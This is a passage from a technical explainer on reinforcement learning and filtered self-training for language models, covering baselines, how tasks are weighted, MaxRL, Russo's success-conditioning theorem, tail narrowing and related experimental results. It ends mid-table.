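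The argument also covers baselines that vary within an attempt, if they depend only on what came before each action. In their last reinforcement learning run, Prignano and colleagues use a critic, a network that predicts from the text so far whether the attempt will succeed. In the date-bug run, a critic would give the repair more credit than the bad edit, because success looked less likely just before the repair than just before the bad edit. In its simplest form, a critic leaves the expected update unchanged. The version in *Limite 1B* also relies partly on the critic's later predictions, so it is only approximately unbiased.

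### Relative and fixed penalties

Two common ways to penalize failure give different results when every attempt at a task fails. GRPO's penalty is relative to the group average, so it vanishes in that case. With a fixed reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and no baseline, a group of eight failed attempts still produces an update, which makes all eight less likely.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) uses these fixed rewards to argue that fine-tuning on correct solutions approximates policy gradient. It assumes that right and wrong solutions differ at only a few steps, where their gradients are equal and opposite. This assumption is unnecessary because a reward of +1 or −1 equals $2(R - \tfrac12)$, which is a baseline of one half with a doubled step, so the expected update is exactly $2\nabla p$.

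The two schemes differ in practice on individual batches. If the policy can't solve a task at all, the expected update is zero under both, but the fixed penalty still moves the model away from the attempts it sampled. The probability it removes goes to other attempts, which could include one that works, but the update contains no information about which. Repeated steps on the same batch make this more dangerous, because the log-probability of a failed attempt has no lower limit and the penalty can keep pushing it down. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of STaR, ReST and ReST-EM to leaving out the failures, which gives the objective an upper bound.

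If the agent quit in all eight attempts at the date bug, only a fixed penalty would discourage quitting there. That penalty would also discourage everything else the agent did in those attempts.

### Weighting across tasks

The factor $1/p$ is harmless for a single task, but with many tasks it determines which ones the model learns most from. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts each at an easy bug, which it fixes half the time, and a hard bug, which it fixes 5% of the time. This yields 50 successes on the first and five on the second. There are two natural ways to train on them:

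- **Pool all the successes.** Each success counts equally, so the hard bug supplies five of 55 examples. Summed over tasks, the expected update is proportional to $\sum_x \nabla p(x)$, the gradient of the average success rate. This is the same objective as REINFORCE.
- **Average within each task first.** Each task then has the same total weight, and a success on the hard bug counts ten times as much as one on the easy bug. The expected update follows $\sum_x \nabla \log p(x)$, provided that there are enough attempts to find successes on every task.

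Many recipes fall between pooling and per-task averaging. ReST-EM, for example, keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem. With 32 attempts per problem, this cap takes effect at a success rate of about 30%. A problem's weight is constant below that rate, as with pooling, and falls roughly as $1/p$ above it, as with per-task averaging. The cap thus reduces the influence of easy problems without giving extra weight to the hardest.

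Davis and Recht generalize this by showing that each common choice of weights amounts to maximizing some increasing function of the success rate $p$: $p$ itself for REINFORCE, approximately $\log p$ for averaging over each task's successes, and approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. The arcsine arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when rewards are 0 or 1.

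They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$. For a single question, the functions all describe the same problem, and for many questions, a sufficiently flexible model would maximize all of them by always answering correctly. But the choice can matter a lot if the model is too small to answer every question correctly, or stops training well before it can.

### MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for maximizing $\log p$ rather than $p$, where $p$ is the total probability that a model answers correctly. Ordinary supervised learning maximizes $\log p$. When a model has to write out its reasoning first, calculating $p$ takes too much computation, so developers use reinforcement learning, which maximizes $p$ instead of $\log p$. The paper's method, MaxRL, tries to maximize $\log p$ using samples.

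Its basic estimator samples $N$ attempts at a task, of which $K$ succeed, and averages $g$ over the successes:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, g(\tau_i), \qquad \hat g = 0 \text{ if } K = 0.$$

This is one step of filtered self-training with per-task averaging. REINFORCE differs only in dividing by $N$ instead of $K$.

The expected value is easy to find. The group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and when it does, the average over successes has expected value $\nabla p / p$. The product of these also has an interpretation in terms of pass@k, whose gradient is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$:

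$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

With $N = 1$, the sum has only the pass@1 term, which is the REINFORCE objective. As $N$ grows, the sum approaches $\nabla \log p$, because $\log p = -\sum_{k\ge1} (1-p)^k/k$. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective in MaxRL, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

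The table gives the weight that multiplies $\nabla p$ for each task. The GRPO column assumes large groups.

| Success rate | REINFORCE, or pooled successes | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO favors hard tasks less than MaxRL does.

In practice MaxRL also subtracts the average of $g$ over all $N$ attempts, which reduces noise. Failures then have a weight of −1 and successes a weight of $N/K - 1$. Each success gets +3 when two of eight attempts succeed, and +0.14 when seven do. The researchers skip groups in which every attempt fails, which they found worked better than penalizing them.

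They tested the method in four settings:

- **Image classification.** Here one can compute $\log p$ exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training, while REINFORCE made hardly any progress from a low initial success rate.
- **Mazes.** A 3-million-parameter model trained on a million distinct mazes. MaxRL with four attempts per maze outperformed RLOO with 128. (RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other attempts in the group.) With 16 attempts, MaxRL outperformed GRPO with 128.
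- **Grade-school mathematics.** A 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over one small dataset. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about ten passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at around 30 and kept improving.
- **Harder mathematics.** For Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL raised pass@k above both the original model and the GRPO-trained one in seven of eight comparisons.

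All the reinforcement learning methods compared here penalize failures and use fresh samples, so the gains probably come from how MaxRL weights tasks. A factor that seems only to adjust the learning rate in the single-task identity can therefore greatly affect the trained model.

Giving hard tasks more weight can make the update noisier. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) points out that once a group contains any success, MaxRL gives the average success direction the same weight whether it comes from one success or 32, while REINFORCE scales it down to 1/32 when there is only one. Because an average over a single success is much noisier, the paper considers a family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$, with REINFORCE at $\gamma = 0$ and the logarithm at $\gamma = 1$. It argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on the noise and on the measure of performance. The analysis is theoretical, with only a stylized example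 to illustrate it.

Averaging within each task also gives more weight to the lucky guesses that an outcome filter lets through on hard tasks. A developer who uses MaxRL on yes-or-no questions would need a better check on the reasoning than one who pools the successes across tasks.

### What the equivalence assumes

The identity concerns the expected value of one gradient step, and it requires several things that training runs often lack:

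- **One step per batch.** After the first step, the model has changed but the data have not. Russo shows that further steps on the same successes are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current model. They move it toward the success-conditioned policy, which acts as the model that produced the batch did on the occasions when it succeeded.
- **Fresh samples.** The attempts must be on-policy. Russo accordingly describes REINFORCE as the special case of imitating success in which the developer draws new samples after every update.
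- **Enough samples.** A batch with no successes gives filtering nothing to learn from, however good the average over many batches would be. Small groups also affect the baseline slightly. GRPO's group average includes the attempt it judges, which, before the division by the standard deviation, shortens the expected update by one eighth in groups of eight without turning it.
- **No clipping.** PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. Filtered fine-tuning has no such limit.
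- **Equal weight per token.** The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long failure gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

The *Limite 1B* report derives the identity in an appendix, but its training runs depart far from these conditions. The runs average between seven and 19 updates for each version of the model that generates samples. Except at the start of a run, even the first update on a batch uses samples from an older version. The developers also ignore tokens whose probability has drifted by more than 0.15 when an update would push it further, and they discard groups in which every sample gets the same result. In the first two runs, reward eventually collapsed, which they attribute to the model drifting too far from the version that had generated the data.

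### "RL in Name Only?"

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO, as developers apply it to language models, reduces to filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. The paper traces this to two structural assumptions: the state is the sequence of tokens so far, and every token in a response gets an equal share of the final reward. Under these assumptions, writing a response resembles making a single choice among all possible responses and receiving one score for it.

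Their derivation starts from the GRPO objective. They drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model, assume that no token reaches the clipping limit, and use the fact that all tokens in a response have the same advantage. This leaves one sum that makes correct responses more likely and another that makes incorrect ones less likely.

The second sum is a problem for the main claim because ordinary filtered fine-tuning doesn't include it. Samineni and colleagues add it, giving correct and incorrect responses fixed weights of equal size, and compare GRPO mainly with this extended version. They also keep clipping, a correction for outdated samples, and the removal of groups with uniform results. The resulting method is close to what most researchers would call policy gradient, so its similarity to GRPO isn't very surprising.

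Under narrower conditions, the identity supports the stronger claim that the expected first step on a task has the same direction as a policy-gradient step even without the failure penalty. This claim doesn't require the first structural assumption, because Russo's proof allows the environment to respond at random. The proof therefore covers a coding agent that reads test results between edits, a case that doesn't fit the picture of a single choice from a menu.

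The experiments used five responses per question on two tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. The table shows percent accuracy for the models that the researchers also trained on successes alone, except one small model that scored zero on Countdown with every method.

| Model and task | GRPO | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
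|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 57.3 | – | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 82.0 | – | 83.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 56.9 | – | 54.9 |

Training on failures alone should work in principle, because setting $b = 1$ in the split above makes failures account for the entire expected update. It may have collapsed on Countdown partly because uniform groups were removed. With five attempts, a failed response counts only if at least one of the other four succeeded, which has a probability of about $4p$ for small $p$. The expected update on a hard task therefore almost vanishes. Training on successes avoids this problem because a group with a single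 success is always mixed. But removing uniform groups can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model also started near zero on GSM8K, where training on failures alone was enough.

On Countdown, incorrect responses eventually became much longer under GRPO and under training on both successes and failures, but not under training on successes alone. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to the division by length, which reduces the penalty per token for longer wrong answers. They therefore doubt that longer responses are a sign of better reasoning.

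Training on successes alone always scored slightly below GRPO on GSM8K, but within 5 points. On Countdown, it ranged from 6 points ahead to 18 behind. By the identity, both methods have the same expected direction for the first step on a given task, so that direction can't explain the gaps. At least three other explanations remain: noisier updates, different weighting across tasks, and the several updates that the researchers made on each batch of samples. The two methods differed in both noise and task weighting, and repeated updates could have widened either difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

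## What repeated rounds of imitating success do

Collecting a batch of successful attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train on it for many steps before sampling again. Only the first of these steps follows the policy gradient, and the rest move the model toward the success-conditioned policy.

### The rule for the new policy

Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the chance that the old model takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $V(s)$ be its chance of eventual success from that situation, and $Q(s,a)$ its chance of success once it has taken the action. The supervised loss on a large set of successes is lowest when the model takes each action as often as the successful attempts did. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is

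$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

An action becomes more likely if it raises the chance of success and less likely if it lowers that chance. The table applies this rule to an agent that has just broken a test. The agent's chance of success at that point is $V = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.15$.

| | Repair | Quit | Unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|---|
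| Probability before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success afterwards, $Q$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Probability after one round | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Probability after two rounds | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |

The chance of success rises from 15% to 50% and then to 58%, and quitting disappears in the first round. But this only works if some attempts broke the test and still succeeded. If none did, $V$ is zero, and the rule does not define what the model should do after breaking the test.

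If the agent's later behavior stays the same, $n$ rounds multiply each action's original probability by $Q^n$ and rescale the results to sum to one. In a longer task, the later behavior improves too, so $Q$ changes from round to round.

### Russo's theorem

A trust-region method searches for the policy with the largest estimated improvement among those close to the old one. The new policy must stay close because the estimate is based on situations the old policy encountered, and a very different policy would encounter others. Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy exactly solves one such optimization problem.

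The quantity to maximize is the advantage $Q - V$ of the new policy's actions, averaged over the situations that the old policy visits. The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\bigr)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

weighted by how often successful attempts visit each situation. Nobody has to choose the limit on this distance. It equals the "action-influence", weighted in the same way:

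$$I(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]}{V(s)^2}.$$

Action-influence is large when the old model's chance of success depends heavily on which action it takes. It is zero if all the model's actions work equally well, or if the model always takes the same one.

In every situation, the action-influence equals both the distance the policy moves and the relative improvement from taking one action with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. To see why, rewrite the rule as

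$$\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)}.$$

The relative change in an action's probability equals its relative advantage. Squaring both sides and averaging over the old policy shows that the chi-squared divergence equals the action-influence. The average relative advantage under the new policy also equals this number. The new policy is optimal because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of a given size produces the largest expected advantage when the relative changes are proportional to the advantages. In the example above, going from 15% to 50% is a relative improvement of 2.33, and the chi-squared divergence and action-influence are also 2.33.

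Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the chance of success in any situation. The theorem also suggests that a developer can estimate the improvement without running the new model, by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities on successful attempts already collected. Russo leaves open how well this works in large training runs.

### When one round achieves almost nothing

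Russo illustrates the method's weakness with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The old policy picks each half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After one round, the new policy picks arm 2 with probability 0.505, and its success rate is 0.50005. The best possible rate is 0.505, so the round has closed 1% of the gap between the old rate and the best one. The action-influence is 0.0001.

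Each round multiplies the odds of choosing arm 2 by $0.505/0.495$, so the policy takes 110 rounds to choose arm 2 at least 90% of the time and 230 rounds to reach 99%. A method that estimated the two success rates directly could switch to arm 2 as soon as it had enough data.

Finite batches make this worse. With 100 successes per round, chance typically shifts an arm's share by about 5 percentage points, ten times as much as selection does in the first round. A slightly advantageous gene spreads through a small population by the same arithmetic, and a standard approximation from genetics implies that the policy would eventually settle on the worse arm about one time in eight.

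The bandit is an extreme case, but long tasks may contain many choices like it. For example, rerunning the test suite one more time probably changes an agent's chance of success only slightly, so filtered self-training would change how often the agent does it only slightly per round.

### Behavior that the starting model seldom shows

The chi-squared divergence divides by the old probability, so raising the probability of a rare action increases it a lot, while dropping a common action increases it only a little. If a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, switching to always choosing the first gives a divergence of 1.04, while switching to always choosing the third gives 49. TRPO, the trust-region method that PPO approximates, uses a different measure, which doesn't allow a policy to drop any action completely.

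Russo also compares the chi-squared limit with one based on the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of how far a policy has moved. Suppose the old policy takes some action with a small probability $\delta$. As $\delta$ gets smaller, the highest probability a new policy can give that action shrinks like $\sqrt{\delta}$ under a fixed chi-squared limit, and much more slowly, like $1/\log(1/\delta)$, under a fixed KL limit. If both limits are set to 1, an action with probability 1 in 10,000 can rise to about 1% under chi-squared and about 16% under KL. For an action with probability 1 in 100 million, the figures are 0.01% and about 7%.

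In filtered self-training the limit isn't fixed, so the outcome depends on how well the alternatives work. Because $Q$ can't exceed 1, a round multiplies an action's probability by at most $1/V$. Suppose that after breaking the test, the agent reverts its edit only 1% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, while patching, its usual response, succeeds 30% of the time. Although reverting works three times as often, it takes five rounds to become the usual response, with its probability rising to 2.9%, 8%, 21%, 45% and then 71%.

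If patching never worked, every success would contain a revert, and a single exact round would make reverting certain. But at a success rate of 0.9% per attempt, only 7% of eight-attempt batches would contain a success. Filtered self-training therefore spreads a rare behavior quickly if it's the only way to succeed and the batch happens to include it, but slowly if the model already has a mediocre alternative.

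An action with probability zero stays at zero, because the method has no forced exploration. A neural network can partly avoid this, since training on one action may also make similar actions more likely.

### How far the theorem applies

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeating the same update indefinitely converges to the best possible policy if all rewards are strictly positive and the policy can take any form in each situation. But a policy that always takes the same action no longer changes, and Russo notes that repeated rounds could stall if they collapse onto a poor policy of this kind.

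With rewards of 0 and 1, training can also eliminate an action too early. If the agent never writes a clean fix after reverting its edit, reverting has $Q = 0$, and one exact round eliminates it, even if reverting would have become the best option a few rounds later, once the agent had learned to write the fix.

For text generation, the exact target is too good to describe real training. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so $Q$ for that token equals $V$ for the longer text. When one multiplies the ratios $Q/V$ along an attempt $\tau$, the intermediate terms cancel:

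$$\pi_+(\tau) = \pi_0(\tau)\,\frac{R(\tau)}{V(s_0)}.$$

If the model matched the target exactly, every failed text would get probability zero, so the model should succeed every time after a single round. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, point out that this doesn't happen in practice, and conclude that a realistic theory has to account for limited data. To match the target, a model would have to predict accurately at each token how likely the text so far was to lead to a correct answer, which on a hard problem is close to having already solved it.

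Russo bounds how much an imperfect fit can change the success rate. In a deterministic setting, the trained model's success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the target's, where $\Delta$ is the excess supervised loss over a whole attempt. An excess of only 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens, and the bound then allows a difference of 71 percentage points. The bound can be even weaker when the environment is random, because successful attempts also contain lucky events that imitating the actions doesn't reproduce.

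### A lower bound on the success rate

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, which doesn't require an exact fit. Let $J(\theta)$ be the success rate of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that produced the attempts. One can write $J$ as an average over the old attempts by weighting each with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Since $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for every positive $x$,

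$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[R(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the supervised loss on the successes, up to a scaling factor and the constant. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate. The first step of the proof assumes that the new model produces only texts that the old one could have produced, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states explicitly in its version.

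The inequality is exact only when $x = 1$, where the new model gives the successes the same probabilities as the old one. At the start of a round, the bound and the true success rate are equal, and so are their gradients, which is the one-step identity again. As training goes on, the bound falls further below the true rate. If a model began at 20% and reached the exact success-conditioned policy for text, the bound would be $0.2 \times (1 + \log 5)$, or 52%, while the true rate would be 100%. Late in a round, a further reduction in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is still improving.

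Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to successes that have become more likely since sampling. They compute the weights with a slightly older copy of the model being trained, and limit their range because extreme weights would make training noisy. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and outperformed one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The experiment used a fixed, curated dataset, so it tested the weighting but not repeated self-training.

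### Many goals at once

The guarantee of improvement can fail when a model trains on many goals and learns from whatever each attempt achieved. A developer labels every attempt with the outcome it reached and trains the model to imitate the attempt when asked for that outcome, so an attempt that missed its intended goal counts as a success at another.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this first averages the model's behavior over all the goals it was pursuing, then reweights the averaged behavior by $Q$. The averaging can hurt performance more than the reweighting improves it. In their example, with one decision and two goals, the trained policies score about 13% worse than the initial policies. They also prove that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse, and that a larger model or more data would not solve the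 problem.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose that action 1 leads to outcome A 60% of the time and otherwise to B, while action 2 leads to B 60% of the time and otherwise to A. When asked for A, the model takes action 1 in 90% of cases and gets A 58% of the time. When asked for B, it takes action 2 in 90% of cases. If the developer asks for both equally often and pools the attempts, the two actions are equally common. Among the attempts that reached A, 60% used action 1, so the retrained model takes action 1 only 60% of the time when asked for A, and its success rate falls to 52%. Another round changes neither figure. If the developer had kept only attempts that reached the outcome the model was asked for, the model would have taken action 1 more often when asked for A, in 93% of cases instead of 90%.

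Most filtered self-training of language models works in this second way. An attempt counts as a success only on the task for which the model made it. The task description is part of the situation, so different tasks don't share situations, and their successes aren't averaged together. Eysenbach and colleagues find no harm from averaging in that case, and the method reaches the best policy when there is a single goal and the updates are exact. The counterexample matters mainly to developers who want to reuse failed attempts by relabeling them.

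Randomness causes a separate problem for relabeling methods. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) showed that one such method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy when outcomes are partly random. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the results change continuously near deterministic environments, so a small amount of randomness should do little damage.

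### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

In actual training runs, the gains from repeated rounds usually shrink quickly. Liu and colleagues explain this with a guarantee that depends on the number of successes in each round. Leaving out a small correction, it has the form

$$V_{t+1} \ge 1 - \gamma - \frac{k}{\sqrt{n V_t}},$$

where $V_t$ is the success rate after $t$ rounds, $n$ the number of questions attempted per round, $\gamma$ a small share of unusually difficult questions, and $k$ a constant. A better model produces more successes, which improve the next round, but this feedback has diminishing returns. With made-up values of $\gamma = 0.05$ and $k/\sqrt{n} = 0.2$, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed 58%, then 69%, then 71%, and the guarantee hardly rises after that. For a model that starts below about 5%, the formula guarantees no improvement at all.

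The training data also shifts toward easy problems. With eight attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time contributes nothing in two rounds out of three. Ding, Xi and colleagues studied this loss of hard problems, known as tail narrowing, in four models (*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, 2024). They first trained each model on human-written solutions, then ran several rounds of self-training, restarting from the pre-trained model each time. The largest gains came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than after training on the human solutions alone.

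The table shows their results with eight attempts per problem. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on three mathematics tests. For the second-to-last column, the researchers let the model make as many as 128 attempts at hard problems. For the last, they gave it the opening steps of a known solution to each hard problem and let it continue.

| Model | Training problems solved | Human solutions only | Self-training | More attempts at hard problems | Opening steps provided |
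|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8% | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |

Ordinary self-training lowered the scores of two of the four models. Extra attempts at hard problems helped all four, but for Llama2-7B they took seven times as many samples in total. Giving the model the opening steps of a solution worked better and needed far fewer samples, but those steps are outside information, so the model no longer learns only from its own successes.

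Covering the hard problems in the training data isn't enough. When Ding and colleagues showed Llama2-7B the correct answer as a hint, as in STaR's rationalization, it produced accepted solutions to 99% of the training problems but scored only 23.4. When they showed it the opening steps instead, it solved 82% and scored 25.9. This fits the worry that a model shown the answer writes justifications that don't help it learn to find answers itself.

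In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that reasons about images. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated data and the hardest was nearly absent. Over five rounds, the model's answers to the hardest problems became 56.5% shorter. They were the longest answers in the first round and the shortest by the fifth, when they averaged 136 tokens.

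They also report that problems the model always solves made up a growing share of the data. That is partly a sign of success, because a model that improves will reliably solve more problems. The shortening of the answers is more worrying. One possible cause is that correct answers to the hardest problems are often lucky guesses, which can be short, and that each round of imitation makes guessing more common. Some self-generated answers had fewer than ten tokens and contained no reasoning.

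More sampling did not prevent the plateau. A model trained with 16 attempts per problem was 3.89 points ahead of one trained with four after the first round, but 0.39 points behind after the fifth. Self-training with eight attempts still raised accuracy on the main test from 23.7% to 42.8%. Repeating the successes on hard problems until every solved problem had equal weight raised it to 45.7%, without any new samples. Some of the damage therefore comes from pooling successes across problems, which gives easy problems more weight. REINFORCE also weights problems this way, so discarding failures doesn't cause this part of the damage.

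### Five generations of planning models

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3 4B improved over five rounds and solved longer problems. They wanted to simulate what happens when users select a model's good outputs by publishing them and the next model trains on those outputs. They tested the model on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks for each. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it plans the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes through a maze.

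In each generation, the model attempted every task, and a program checked its plans. The researchers added the valid plans to those from all earlier generations, kept one solution per task, and fine-tuned the latest model on the result. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401% in Rovers. Most of the gain came in the first three generations. The researchers also ran the process for ten generations and saw no sign of collapse.

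The percentages are large partly because the model started low. In Blocksworld it went from 52 solved tasks to 154, which is still only 15% of the total. The test tasks were the same ones that supplied the training data, so some of the gain could be memorization. But memorization can't have been very effective, because the fifth generation trained on solutions to 356 Blocksworld tasks and solved fewer than half that many. Exact success conditioning would have solved all 356, so the actual fine-tuning fell far short of the theoretical target.

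When the researchers trained on all outputs, valid or not, the fifth generation solved 79 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 154 for the filtered version, even though the unfiltered version used 4,017 training examples, more than eleven times as many.

The later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. Plans for the same task did not get consistently longer, so the later models were probably solving harder tasks. This is the opposite of tail narrowing, and the way Corrêa and colleagues built the training set may explain it. An easy task could contribute only one example, however often the model solved it, and a hard task solved once stayed in the data for all later generations. Ding and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, instead trained each round on the latest model's successes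 and let easy problems contribute many examples. When Corrêa and colleagues kept several solutions per task, performance got worse.

Reasoning did not get significantly longer over the generations. Its average length changed by around 2,000 tokens, decreasing slightly in Blocksworld and Sokoban and increasing in Rovers. Corrêa and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where models often reason at greater length as training continues. But when a task had several valid solutions, they kept the one with the shortest plan, and broke ties by choosing the one with the fewest reasoning tokens. Because this rule favored brevity, the experiment can't show whether selecting for success alone would have left the length of reasoning unchanged.

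## What penalizing failures adds in practice

In experiments so far, penalizing failures adds little to a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but it helps the model keep several different ways of solving a problem. It can also make training unstable, especially when the samples come from an older version of the model.

### Why equal averages can produce different models

With fresh samples, updates with and without a failure penalty are equal on average. But individual batches differ from the average, and this noise affects the variety of the model's outputs. Suppose an agent has just broken a test and can make repair A, make repair B or quit. Both repairs always work. The agent chooses each repair 40% of the time and quits 20% of the time. The table shows how a single sampled attempt changes the scores of A, B and quitting, in that order, for a step size of 1.

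| Sampled attempt | Successes only ($b=0$) | Average reward as baseline ($b=0.8$) | Failures only ($b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | +0.60, −0.40, −0.20 | +0.12, −0.08, −0.04 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Repair B | −0.40, +0.60, −0.20 | −0.08, +0.12, −0.04 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Quit | 0, 0, 0 | +0.32, +0.32, −0.64 | +0.40, +0.40, −0.80 |
| Average | +0.08, +0.08, −0.16 | +0.08, +0.08, −0.16 | +0.08, +0.08, −0.16 |

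All three methods discourage quitting equally on average. But with successes only, each success moves the gap between A and B by 1.0 in a random direction. With the average reward as the baseline, each success moves the gap by 0.2, and with failures only, it doesn't move the gap at all. Once one repair gets ahead by chance, the agent samples it more often and that repair tends to stay ahead, so the agent can stop using a good repair. With very small steps the random movements would mostly cancel out, but larger steps let them build up.

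Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive a general rule for this. If the model has a separate score $h_i$ for each possible attempt $i$, the update is

$$\Delta h_i = \eta\,\bigl(A_i\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ sampled}] - C\,\pi_i\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A_i$ the weight on the attempt, $\pi_i$ its probability and $C$ the sum of the weights in the group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so attempts outside the sample get no direct update. With successes only, $C$ is positive and every unsampled attempt loses score, including those that would have worked. With failures only, $C$ is negative and unsampled attempts gain score in proportion to their current probability.

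This describes only the direct effect, because real networks share parameters between attempts. Training runs also usually make several updates per batch and clip large changes in probability, which can make the methods diverge further.

### Accuracy on a single attempt

Early comparisons gave mixed results. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with a form of expert iteration in which Llama 2 models trained on their own correct solutions. Expert iteration did best in most cases and needed about as many samples as PPO. Havrilla and colleagues suggested that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already produce, so PPO's added complexity would bring little benefit.

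Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit from using failures in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*. Training on a model's own correct solutions worked as well as training on about twice as much data from a stronger model, and adding failed solutions raised this to about eight times as much. But the researchers gave separate credit to individual steps, so the eightfold figure isn't evidence about penalties based only on the final outcome.

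Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared outcome-based methods more directly. RAFT, their version of filtered self-training, samples four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems per round and always continues from the current model. RAFT++ adds two features of PPO, weighting each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling and clipping large changes. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests. REINFORCE here uses rewards of +1 and −1 with no further baseline.

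| Method | Failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
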